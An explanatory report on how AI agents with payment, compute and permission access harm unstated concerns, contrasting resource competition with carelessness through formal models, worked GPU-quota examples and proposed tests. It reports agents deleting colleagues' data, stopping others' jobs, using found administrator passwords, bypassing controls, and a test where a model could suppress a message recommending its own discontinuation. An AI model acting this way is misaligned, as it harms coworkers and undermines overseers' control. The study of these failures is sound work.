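# Side effects of AI agents that draw on shared compute, money and permissions: resource competition or carelessness

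## What agents are given, and what else depends on it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps with little human input. For example, an agent with a browser and a payment card can book a hotel, whereas a chatbot can only recommend one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent by its tools, which let it do things like run code, call outside software services and message other agents. To do any of this, an agent needs resources that people already use for other purposes, such as money, computing time, passwords and permission to change records. It can therefore complete its task but damage something that nobody mentioned in the instructions.

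An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The stated task is what the principal asks the agent to achieve and judges it on. Hardly any instruction lists everything its author cares about. Someone who asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon also cares that the rent money stays in the account and that the new booking does not wipe another entry from the family calendar, and would not expect to have to say so. These are unstated concerns, which are things that the principal or other people care about but the stated task leaves out. (In formal models, the stated task is called the "proxy objective" and the unstated concern the "omitted attribute".) A side effect is damage that an agent does to an unstated concern while working on its stated task.

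An agent can cause such damage by using up a resource its task needs, as when it spends the rent money on the flight, or through carelessness, as when it saves over a calendar entry though an empty slot would have served just as well. Which of these better describes what agents do is an empirical question, and the answer affects what should be done about the damage.

### How much agents may now do

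Agents increasingly use tools that act rather than tools that only read. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them follow the Model Context Protocol, the leading open standard for connecting outside software to an agent. Among the roughly 42,500 with download figures, tools that change something in the world (edit a file, send an email, transfer cryptocurrency) rose from 27% to 65% of use, as measured by downloads. Downloads count installations rather than how often agents call a tool, and Stein cautions that they may mostly show what developers are trying out.

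How long agents run unattended is easier to measure within a single product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic found that the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. Anthropic has since reported that the average user spends 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

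Anthropic sees only single actions, not whole sessions, from agents that its customers build. In a sample of 998,481 such actions, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard (such as restricted permissions), 73% seemed to have a person involved, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. A Claude model classified the actions, and Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation.

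Controls vary considerably between products. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four others that run on their own. Four browser agents asked for approval only at risky steps such as logging in or paying.

### Money and compute

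Payment companies are opening their networks to agents. In June 2026, OpenAI and Visa announced that agents inside OpenAI's products would be able to pay wherever merchants take Visa. The user sets spending caps, approval thresholds and merchant restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the more cautious product that followed in November. It was at first available only to some US subscribers, the agent never has the actual card details, and every purchase requires a security check. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on amount, category or period.

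Trading accounts already work more like that. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets users cap each trade an agent makes and the total it trades in 24 hours. It has also added an automatic stop. When the portfolio falls below a threshold the user has chosen, the agent places no more trades until the user switches trading back on (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades*, 2026). The caps limit what the agent may use, while the automatic stop responds to what has happened to the user's remaining savings, which is often the unstated concern.

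Money is a rival resource, meaning that one party's use of it leaves less for others. Those others may be the principal, who has different plans for it, or a department that draws on the same account. A shared budget is a limited quantity that both the stated task and an unstated concern draw on. The harm from sharing depends on slack, the unused part of the budget. If a team has $10,000 for the quarter and would never have spent more than $6,000, an agent can use $4,000 without causing a loss anyone would have noticed. Any spending beyond that takes money from someone's plans. A spending limit caps what the agent can spend, but it does not indicate where the slack runs out.

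People outside the budget can lose money too. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis of US law, explains that a transfer from a consumer's bank account counts as authorised if the consumer handed over the credentials, even when the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. The consumer then bears the loss. With a credit card, the consumer can dispute charges for goods that never arrived or that the consumer did not accept, and in practice the merchant pays. The law has not settled how losses are divided between the consumer and the company that supplied the agent.

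Compute is processing time, mostly on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. A compute quota might be a number of GPU hours on a company's own machines, or a monthly allowance of tokens, the fragments of text by which model providers measure and bill for use. Colleagues whose jobs wait in the same queue depend on the same compute. Like money, compute used for one job is unavailable for another, but unlike money it can't be saved, so an hour that a company's chips stand idle on Sunday night is lost. An agent that fills idle hours displaces no other job, but the same agent running at ten on a weekday morning may hold up a whole team. It is therefore hard to judge the harm from the size of a quota without knowing when the agent uses it.

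The separation between money and compute is also weakening. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex programming agents could eventually use payment credentials to buy more inference (the running of a trained model) within limits the user sets. An agent short of compute could then buy more with money budgeted for something else, and a quota on GPU hours would no longer limit its total compute use.

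### Access, and systems that belong to others

A permission is a right or credential that lets an agent act on a system. Some permissions are very broad. Stein found that the growth in tools that act came mainly from general-purpose ones that let an agent operate a computer or a browser. An agent can also end up with more access than anyone intended. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, told IT Brew in *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026) that people open up permissions to solve one problem and then forget to close them.

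Everyone who works with the same database, code repository or calendar as an agent depends on what the agent does there. But an agent's use of a permission doesn't normally leave less access for others. When it reads a customer file, for example, everyone else with access can still read it. A permission does let the agent reach more things, so a single wrong step can damage more of them. Stein makes a related point that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the tools available determine whether that tendency leads to harm.

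The exceptions involve limits that administrators attach to a permission. A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given period. When a whole office shares one connection to a mapping service, an agent that sends a thousand requests a minute can shut everyone else out. A lock gives one program exclusive use of a record while it makes changes, so an agent that takes a lock and then stalls keeps colleagues waiting. Storage quotas can also fill up. In all three cases, people keep their permissions but can run out of requests, turns at the record or disk space.

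An agent can also lack a permission it needs, and the harmless way to get it is to ask. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stops on its own, 12% of the time it does so to request missing credentials, tokens (digital keys, not fragments of text) or access.

Finally, agents use resources that their principals don't own, such as websites, booking systems and telephone lines run by other people. The other users of these systems depend on them as much as the owners do. When demand nears the limit of server capacity or staff time, an agent's use leaves less for everyone else. Stein suggests that agents able to click and make calls could flood government websites or emergency lines built for human callers, but adds that such large-scale harms remain mostly theoretical.

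A company can split its GPU hours between an agent and a research team, but the owner of a public website has no such arrangement with strangers' agents. Staufer and colleagues note that these owners may have no relationship with an agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms. The existing convention is robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a site that automated visitors should avoid. It was designed for search-engine crawlers, and agents that carry out errands for a user often ignore it. Six of the 30 agents in the index explicitly identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests so that sites can verify their origin. Site owners will struggle to set aside a separate share of capacity for agents they cannot recognise.

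Some owners have responded by blocking agents. *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul* (Arvinte, 2026), a Romanian summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says that United Airlines said it would keep AI assistants out of its booking systems and that Amazon blocked purchases by Meta's assistant Muse in September. The concerns it reports are more about fraud, returns and legal liability than overload, so the blocks are poor evidence that agents are crowding anyone out.

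### Competition and carelessness

Suppose a manager asks an agent to put a large training video on an office's shared drive. The drive doesn't have room for the video until the agent deletes a colleague's archive of old drafts. This is resource competition, a side effect in which the harm frees or obtains something that advances the stated task.

In a second office, the drive has plenty of room. The agent saves the video under a name that a colleague has already used for last year's version, overwriting the old file. Any other name would have worked. This side effect is carelessness, because the harm does nothing to help the agent complete its stated task. A colleague has lost a file in both offices, so a list of missing files would not show whether the cause was resource competition or carelessness.

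The word "obtains" extends the first definition to permissions. Suppose an agent lacks permission to write to a folder and gets in with an administrator's password it found in an old email. This counts as resource competition, even though the agent has used nothing up, because it gained something the task needed by breaching a restriction that others relied on.

A skipped check or precaution doesn't fit neatly under either resource competition or carelessness if it would have used the agent's own time, tokens or money. In the second office, looking at the folder's contents would have taken one more step. Losing the old file didn't help the upload, but skipping the look saved the agent that step. When the saving is that small, "carelessness" seems the right word. But if a proper check meant reading ten thousand documents out of a fixed token allowance, protecting the colleague's files and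 uploading the manager's video would draw on the same budget after all, the agent's capacity for work.

People who look after such systems tend to combine the explanations. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, said in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that agents sometimes delete data, change a configuration or bypass a control because the system optimises for completing the task and does not reliably understand limits a human employee would take for granted. A drive to complete the task would explain the deleted archive but not the overwritten video, which a poor grasp of the limits is enough to explain.

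The two explanations suggest different futures and different remedies. If side effects are mostly carelessness, they may shrink as agents become more competent. Checks and safer tools would speed this up, such as an upload tool that refuses to overwrite files, or the human approval that Cragg recommends for anything irreversible. If side effects are mostly competition, greater competence may make them worse, because an agent that pursues its task harder has more use for shared resources and a better planner finds more of them to take. The remedy would then be to give the agent its own share and block access to the rest, or to charge its budget for what it takes from others, although charging for disk space would not have saved the overwritten video.

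Both expectations are hypotheses and could be wrong. A more capable agent might also be better at working out what its principal would mind, and leave the archive alone. Careless errors might become rarer per action but more numerous overall, because people give capable agents longer jobs and wider permissions. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that the risk rises sharply when someone sets an agent a long, difficult task and walks away. A raw count of incidents cannot separate these possibilities. Comparing matched variants is more likely to do so. These are versions of one test task that differ in a single factor, such as the same upload to a full drive and to a half-empty one. Any consistent change in behaviour then points to that factor.

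## What theory says about a shared budget

The worry that a more capable agent will take more from other people has a mathematical basis. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a powerful machine an incomplete description of what they want, in a world with limited resources. It proves that, under certain conditions, the machine eventually leaves the person worse off than if it had never started, even if it helps at first. One of these conditions is that everything the person cares about draws on the same budget. The model therefore explains harm from competition well but explains very little of the harm from carelessness.

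### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world with L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the principal cares about. The principal's utility U, which measures how good a state is overall, rises whenever any attribute rises.

The agent pursues a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of them. It gives the omitted attributes no weight, so it doesn't aim to harm them but has no reason to protect them.

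The possible states are those where a function C of the attributes is zero or less. C is continuous, so a small change in an attribute changes C only a little. It is also strictly increasing in every attribute, so improving one leaves less room to improve the others. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, restates these conditions in terms of a fixed amount of one resource, such as money, that raises attributes from their minimum.

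The agent changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows. If the proxy has no maximum, it grows without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it began. The same eventually happens when any other pair of attributes is used as the proxy.

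### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

According to Theorem 1, if the agent settles in some final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof works by a swap:

1. Suppose the agent has settled in a state where an omitted attribute k is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower k by a small amount ε. Because C is strictly increasing in k, C falls, which leaves some room under the constraint.
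3. Because C is continuous, the agent can use that room to raise an attribute j in the proxy by some small amount δ.
4. The proxy ignores the loss of k and counts the gain in j, so the new state scores higher. The agent had not reached its maximum after all, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who writes much of the Alignment Newsletter, says the system ends up taking whatever resources supported the forgotten attribute and using them elsewhere.

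This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is not. Choose any level of utility u, however low. Optimising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to u or below if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact. Here this means that the set includes its own boundary and that no attribute can run off to infinity within it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's informal gloss is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
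- An omitted attribute has a sufficiently low lower bound. How low depends on the u chosen.

The theorem's converse also holds. If compactness fails, an agent can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Compactness is hard to picture, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more intuitive condition that guarantees it. They define the sensitivity of attribute i as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), where sᵢ is the attribute's level. This is the utility the principal gains from a little more of the attribute, divided by how much of the constraint it uses up. Proposition 1 guarantees compactness if:

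- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero;
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
- a unit of any attribute always uses up at least some fixed amount of the constraint.

Most of the harm comes from diminishing returns. The agent keeps adding to things the principal already has plenty of by using up things the principal is running short of.

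### One pool of GPU hours, or two

In a hypothetical example, a team has 100 GPU hours for the week. An agent uses x of them for its stated task, and a colleague uses y for a different project. The value to the team is 10√x + 10√y, so the first few hours spent on each project are worth more than the last few. The agent's score depends only on x.

If both draw on one pool, the constraint is x + y ≤ 100, so C is x + y − 100, which rises with both x and y. An even split gives the highest possible value, 141.4. Suppose the agent starts with 20 hours and the colleague with 80, which gives 134.2. One more hour is then worth about 1.12 to the agent's project and 0.56 to the colleague's, so the team benefits when the agent takes some of the colleague's hours. Once the agent has 50 hours, taking more lowers the team's value but still raises the agent's score. The agent ends up with all 100 hours,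 the colleague has none, and the value is 100.

Slack in the pool would only delay this, because the agent does not need the swap in the proof until the pool is full.

Now suppose an administrator gives each of them a fixed quota of 50 hours. The constraints x ≤ 50 and y ≤ 50 can be combined by making C the larger of x − 50 and y − 50. This C is no longer strictly increasing in y. When x is 50, C is zero whether y is 30 or 40. The swap therefore fails at step 2, because taking hours from the colleague doesn't free any for the agent. The agent does best by using its own 50 hours, and if it doesn't take any of the colleague's, the value stays at 141.4.

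But the agent has no reason to leave the colleague's jobs alone either, since its score is the same whatever y is. Suppose it clears out its finished jobs at the end of the day and deletes some of the colleague's by mistake, which leaves y at 25. The value falls to 120.7 and x is still 50. The agent has damaged the omitted attribute, though its score gave it no incentive to. A stronger optimiser would have no more reason to make this mistake, but in the shared pool it would get closer to taking everything.

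The model's shared budget comes from the condition "strictly increasing in every attribute". That is a strong assumption when the attributes include everything a principal values. For example, an agent gains no computing time by leaking a colleague's salary, because keeping it confidential doesn't use up GPU hours.

The square root also puts a limit on how bad things can get, because the colleague's project can't be worth less than zero. To remove that limit, replace 10√y with 10 ln y, which falls without bound as y approaches zero. In the shared pool, the total value is 99.5 when the colleague has one hour left, 53.9 at a hundredth of an hour and −38.2 at a millionth. (To fit this into Theorem 2 exactly, take ln y as the colleague's attribute, since it has no natural lower bound.)

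A guaranteed minimum for the colleague stops the fall in value. If the administrator reserves 10 hours for the colleague, the agent takes the other 90 and the value is 117.9. The best possible split, about 82 hours for the agent and 18 for the colleague, gives 119.5. In this example, a reserve far smaller than an equal share prevents nearly all the harm.

### The efficient robot

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also needed a formal way to distinguish taking resources from wasting them. They considered a principal who checks on the agent at regular intervals and can either give it a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case, the agent raises a proxy attribute by a tiny amount ε and lowers an omitted one by 1/ε, so the damage grows as the gain shrinks. In Proposition 3, they conclude that the best result the principal can guarantee against such an agent is a gain of zero, by switching it off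 immediately.

They found this result unsatisfying because they wanted to study the harm that comes from pursuing a proxy, and we learn little about that from an agent that destroys things for almost no gain. They therefore introduced an "efficient" robot, which never moves to a state if another possible state would score at least as high, change no attribute by more and change at least one by less. This robot lowers omitted attributes only when doing so helps it raise the proxy.

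This corresponds closely to the distinction between competition and carelessness. Suppose the agent and the colleague each start with 50 hours from the shared pool. If the agent moves to 60 hours and leaves the colleague 40, it has acted efficiently, because it took only the ten hours it needed. If it moves to 60 and leaves the colleague 30, it has acted inefficiently, because it could have had the same score with less damage. In the second case, the colleague loses ten hours to competition and another ten to carelessness.

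The careless part harms the team far more. The value falls from 141.4 to 140.7 when the agent takes ten hours, then to 132.2 when it also wastes another ten. Near the even split, an hour is worth almost as much to one project as to the other, so moving it does little harm, but a wasted hour adds nothing to either project. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that competition is always more damaging than carelessness.

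### Remedies in the model

The simplest remedy is to make the agent keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility (Proposition 2). This would protect the colleague's hours from both competition and careless deletion, but the designer would have to protect many attributes without knowing what they all are.

A principal can also keep revising the proxy. Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, small efficient improvements in it also raise true utility. Proposition 4 combines such steps into a sequence. With the original square-root values, the agent that starts with 20 hours could expand until the principal stopped it at 50, where the two sensitivities are equal. The principal must check often enough that the agent can't change much between checks, and the agent must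 not interfere with them. The agent must also be efficient, because one that deletes the colleague's jobs by mistake can do more harm between two checks than its progress is worth.

Proposition 5 combines the two remedies. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent trades one for the other while holding everything else fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state, but it requires everything that both remedies require separately.

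### Effort as a budget

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a similar problem among human employees who have several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. Factory workers paid by the piece, for instance, may neglect or abuse the machines they share, and teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

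Whether this happens depends on how the duties interact in the worker's cost of effort. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, and complements if it makes it less costly. (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same definitions and places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in this line of work.)

With two tasks, the result takes only a few lines to derive. Let t₁ be effort on the measured task, t₂ effort on the unmeasured one, and c(t₁, t₂) the worker's personal cost. The worker adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it pays. The unmeasured task pays nothing extra, so the worker stops where its marginal cost, c₂, is zero. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus because they like it up to a point.)

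When the employer raises the bonus on the measured task, t₁ goes up. To keep c₂ at zero, t₂ has to change by −c₁₂/c₂₂ for each unit of t₁, where c₁₂ is the effect of t₁ on the marginal cost of the unmeasured task and c₂₂ is the effect of t₂ on it. Because c₂₂ is always positive, the bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured task only if c₁₂ is positive, meaning the tasks are substitutes. If c₁₂ is zero, the unmeasured task is unaffected, and if the tasks are complements, it gets more effort.

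Attention is a case of substitution, because an hour spent on one duty is unavailable for another. When the cost of effort depends only on total attention, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus. They suggest that this is why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, since a builder in a hurry may stop being careful. If an employer can separate the care of a machine from its use, the conflict may disappear, as it does with separate GPU quotas.

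Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this result to AI. They note that a designer may think of "get coffee" as one task when it is two: getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. Stronger rewards for the tasks a designer can measure may make a system worse at the others.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss a well-known example in which a robot earns rewards for moving boxes across a room and a vase turns up in its path. The reward doesn't account for the vase. If going round it takes no longer, the robot gains nothing by breaking it, and the damage is careless. They also imagine a time limit that makes it impossible to move all the boxes without knocking the vase over. Adding this limit to the instructions makes time a shared budget, because any time spent going round the vase is lost for moving boxes.

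Holmstrom and Milgrom differ from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell over what an indifferent agent does. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker on a fixed wage, who gains nothing by dividing the day one way rather than another, will divide it as the employer prefers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't assume that an indifferent agent will follow anyone's preferences. With separate quotas, an agent like Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker would leave the colleague's jobs alone, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent might do anything to them. Mathematics can't settle which assumption better describes a language model, because that depends on what the model learned in training.

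### Permissions as a larger set of options

A permission can be modelled as an enlargement of the feasible set, the set of states the agent can bring about. It doesn't belong in the budget as a quantity because it normally isn't used up. With more options, the highest proxy score the agent can reach stays the same or rises. The effect on the attributes the proxy omits depends on which options the permission adds.

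The GPU example, again with square roots and quotas of 50 hours, shows how much this matters.

| The agent may | States it can reach | Where its score is highest | Value to the team there |
|---|---|---|---|
| run its own jobs | x ≤ 50, y = 50 | x = 50, y = 50 | 141.4 |
| also delete the colleague's jobs | x ≤ 50, y ≤ 50 | x = 50, any y | 70.7 to 141.4 |
| also change the quotas | x + y ≤ 100 | x = 100, y = 0 | 100 |

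Permission to delete the colleague's jobs does not improve the agent's score. It does make accidents possible, and the worst accident, at 70.7, is worse for the team than losing every hour to competition. Permission to change the quotas merges two separate budgets into one, which makes the swap from the proof possible again and gives the agent a reason to take the colleague's hours. An administrator who wants to prevent competition should therefore worry most about permissions that let an agent change a limit.

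Getting round a limit usually uses up some resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares that accounts for this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the model as dividing the universe into regions, some of which the agent doesn't care about. A highly capable agent will nearly always take resources from those regions if they are worth more to it than the resources it uses to extract them. A permission can therefore create competition just by making resources easier to take. Suppose an agent would need 60 hours of computing to break into the quota system and would gain 50. It would leave the quotas alone, but if it had an administrator's password and didn't need to break in, it would take the 50 hours.

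Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse which activities an employer should allow. They assume that an employer can more easily forbid an activity altogether than limit how much of it goes on, as with personal phone calls at work. The employer should then forbid activities that tempt the worker to spend too long on them, even if they are more valuable than the permitted ones. The harder it is to measure and reward the main job, the more the employer should forbid. If this carries over to AI agents, those whose work is hardest to evaluate should have the fewest permissions. The analogy is loose, however, because the activities in the model benefit the worker personally.

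### Where real agents depart from the model

Real agents don't optimise completely. Theorems 1 and 2 describe where an agent ends up if it raises its proxy as high as it can go. A language model that works for an hour and then stops may never get near that point. For such an agent, the theory gives the direction of the pressure but not the amount of damage. An agent that stops early may even have done only good, like the one that expanded from 20 hours to 50.

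Many tasks can also be finished. In the model, more of a proxy attribute always raises the score, but an agent whose job needs 60 GPU hours gains nothing from using more. It would stop at 60, leaving the colleague with 40 hours and the value at 140.7. Competition should therefore be worse on open-ended tasks, such as training a model to be as accurate as possible, than on tasks an agent can finish.

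Agents may also give some weight to concerns that nobody mentioned. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) extends the multitask model to AI agents and allows for this. Its agent divides a fixed budget of effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which its evaluators check. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and the rest of its motivation comes from what the principal wants. The unchecked aspects then get less effort than they should, but not necessarily the minimum.

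In the shared GPU pool, if the evaluation gives x the same weight as the team does and λ is one half, the agent takes 80 hours and leaves the colleague 20. The value is 134.2, compared with 100 when the agent maximizes only its score. Giving the colleague partial weight therefore prevents most of the loss.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with 10 tools to 4,950 with 100. Unless the resources for evaluation keep pace, the share of interactions that get checked falls towards zero. The argument is sound about coverage but weaker about harm, because many of the unchecked interactions may hardly matter. Wang and Huang propose experiments to test their predictions but report none. Their model also assumes a shared budget, since all effort comes from one finite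 supply of computation. It can explain why an agent skimps on checks that take effort, but it can't show that side effects in general come from competition.

Attributes can also be complements. Suppose the colleague's project prepares the data that the agent's jobs run on, and each of the colleague's hours supports four of the agent's. If the agent took every hour, it would have no data, so its best choice is to take 80 hours and leave 20. Here C isn't strictly increasing in y, because taking more than 80 hours reduces what the agent can do. Similarly, in Wang and Huang's model, effort on a checked aspect of quality can also improve a correlated aspect that nobody checks. This reduces the neglect of the unchecked aspect but doesn't eliminate it.

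The half-considerate agent chose the same split of 80 and 20. It leaves the colleague 20 hours out of partial concern, while this agent does so because it needs the data. A record of GPU use would look the same for both, but they would behave differently if the data came from somewhere else.

More fundamentally, Shah thinks expected utility maximisation is a poor model of what AI systems will be like by default, though he says this is probably a minority view. If he is right, an agent might ignore a profitable swap because it never looked for one, or damage something for reasons unrelated to any objective. The theorems would still be true of optimisers, but it would take experiments to find out whether they describe language models that act through tools.

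## How to tell competition from carelessness

A competing agent and a careless one should respond differently when their situation changes. An agent that harms others to get something should stop once there is nothing to get, while a careless agent should keep making mistakes. Four tests use this difference, and a hypothetical case illustrates them.

A team shares a machine whose GPU has 80 GB of memory. An agent is asked to train a model that needs 50 GB, and nobody has told it that Mira, a colleague, is running a job on the same GPU. The agent is also allowed to book a second GPU, but only for the evening.

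On Monday, Mira's job holds 40 GB, which leaves too little room for the agent's job. The agent stops her job and starts its own, and she loses a day's work. On Tuesday, her job holds only 20 GB, so there is room for both. The agent tries to close its own crashed run, train-12, but types train-21 and stops Mira's job by mistake, and she again loses a day's work.

| Test | Monday: stops the job for its memory | Tuesday: mistypes the name |
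|---|---|---|
| Did the harm free or obtain something the task then used? | Yes, at least 10 GB | No, the run already had room |
| Does the behaviour vanish when the shortcut stops being useful? | Yes | No |
| Does it rise when the permitted route is blocked? | Yes | No |
| Does it fall when the agent has more slack? | Yes | No |

### Running the tests

An investigator can answer the first question from the logs of a single incident, but answering the other three takes repeated runs of matched variants. The words "then used" matter because nearly any deletion frees something. Tuesday's mistake freed 20 GB that the training run didn't need.

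Luck can make this test give the wrong answer. Suppose the agent mistypes a name on a crowded machine and stops Mira's job. The training run uses the freed room, so the logs look like Monday's. But closing the agent's own crashed run would also have freed enough room, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's efficient robot would have done that. The loss therefore came from carelessness, even though the agent benefited.

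An administrator could make stopping Mira's job useless to the agent by reserving her 40 GB for her account and telling the agent about the reservation. Suppose the agent then stops the job in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when it can use the freed memory. If mistakes are equally likely with and without the reservation, carelessness accounts for 3 of the 12 percentage points and competition for the other 9.

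That assumption may fail, because an agent short of memory probably closes more processes and so has more chances to mistype a name. One solution is to give Mira a second job that uses no GPU memory and has a name equally easy to confuse. Typing mistakes should close each job about equally often, but an agent trying to free memory would leave the second one alone.

The agent also has to notice that the shortcut is useless. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied whether an unsanctioned act would achieve its aim, along with 11 other features of 11 simulated settings. In one setting, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued. Over more than 600,000 runs with 23 language models, whether the act would work had only a small effect on the models' behaviour. The researchers take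 this as some evidence against the view that consequences strongly drive such behaviour, but they don't know whether the models understood the difference, which was often subtler than the other changes. In the benchmark *Instrumental Choices* (2026), by contrast, making a forbidden shortcut more useful had more effect than raising the stakes.

Blocking the permitted route means closing the booking page for the second GPU, which gives Monday's agent more reason to take Mira's memory. Closing the page shouldn't affect typing mistakes, except that obstacles make a job longer and give an agent more chances to go wrong. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, had agents plan trips under constraints such as a budget. The agents met fewer of the constraints when the work was extended beyond 50 steps, and also when the tools were made to fail at random. Jiang and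 Tang attribute this to pressure, but an agent that lost track of a requirement would produce the same result. Counting mistakes per command, rather than per run, would partly correct for the longer jobs.

The variant with the closed booking page also needs to give the agent a harmless option, such as reporting that the training can't start today. Otherwise the agent can only choose between doing harm and failing the task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) suggests that agents have a strong bias towards completing actions, and found that giving them an explicit option to quit made them safer with little loss of performance.

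Slack gives the most precise prediction because an experimenter can vary it by degrees. If Mira's job uses 40 GB and the agent's uses 50, competition should end when the GPU has 90 GB. If the agent stops her job about as often at 80 GB as at 85, and almost never at 90 or 100, that is better evidence of competition than a difference between two sizes. *PropensityBench* (2025) grades pressures such as rising tool costs and approaching deadlines in this way, on levels from 0 to 10. The slack has to be in the resource the agent lacks, since extra GPU memory doesn't help an agent that is short of time. Extra time, though, may reduce mistakes as well as competition.

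### Overeager, mistaken or misaligned

Developers tend to classify incidents by what the agent understood rather than by what it gained. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- It is overeager: it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by deleting something it judged to be in the way.
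- It makes an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as thinking a shared resource is only for testing.
- Someone has planted instructions in a file or web page that redirect it (prompt injection).
- It is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice.

Deleting something in the way matches competition only loosely, as does misjudging what is shared with carelessness. Anthropic's category of overeager behavior also includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, though there is no sign that its task required deleting them.

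In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define an overeager act as one that changes something or reads sensitive data when the prompt doesn't authorise it, even implicitly. In their main example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent deletes the only copy of a live system's passwords along with the rubbish. The definition covers this deletion whether or not it helps with the task.

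*Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, grades 44 cases by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and how much it did to conceal this. The catalogue covers only deliberate acts, so a mistyped name would not qualify.

What an agent knows and what it gains can vary independently. Suppose Monday's agent stopped Mira's job because it needed the memory and believed the job was its own. In Anthropic's terms this is an honest mistake, but the agent also took a resource that its task needed. Either a clear label on the job or a separate share of memory might have prevented it. Counting overeager acts therefore doesn't measure how often agents compete for resources.

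One case from Anthropic's incident log closely resembles Tuesday's mistake. A user told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

### When care costs something

Checking who owned that job would have used some of the agent's own resources. To decide whether such a precaution is worth taking, economists and lawyers have a standard test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 US case about a sunken barge. Under this test, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

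Suppose an agent can look up who owns a job for $0.02 in tokens before stopping it, and that stopping it without checking has a 0.5% chance of destroying work worth $10,000. The expected loss without the check is $50, so a check that always catches the mistake saves, on average, 2,500 times its cost.

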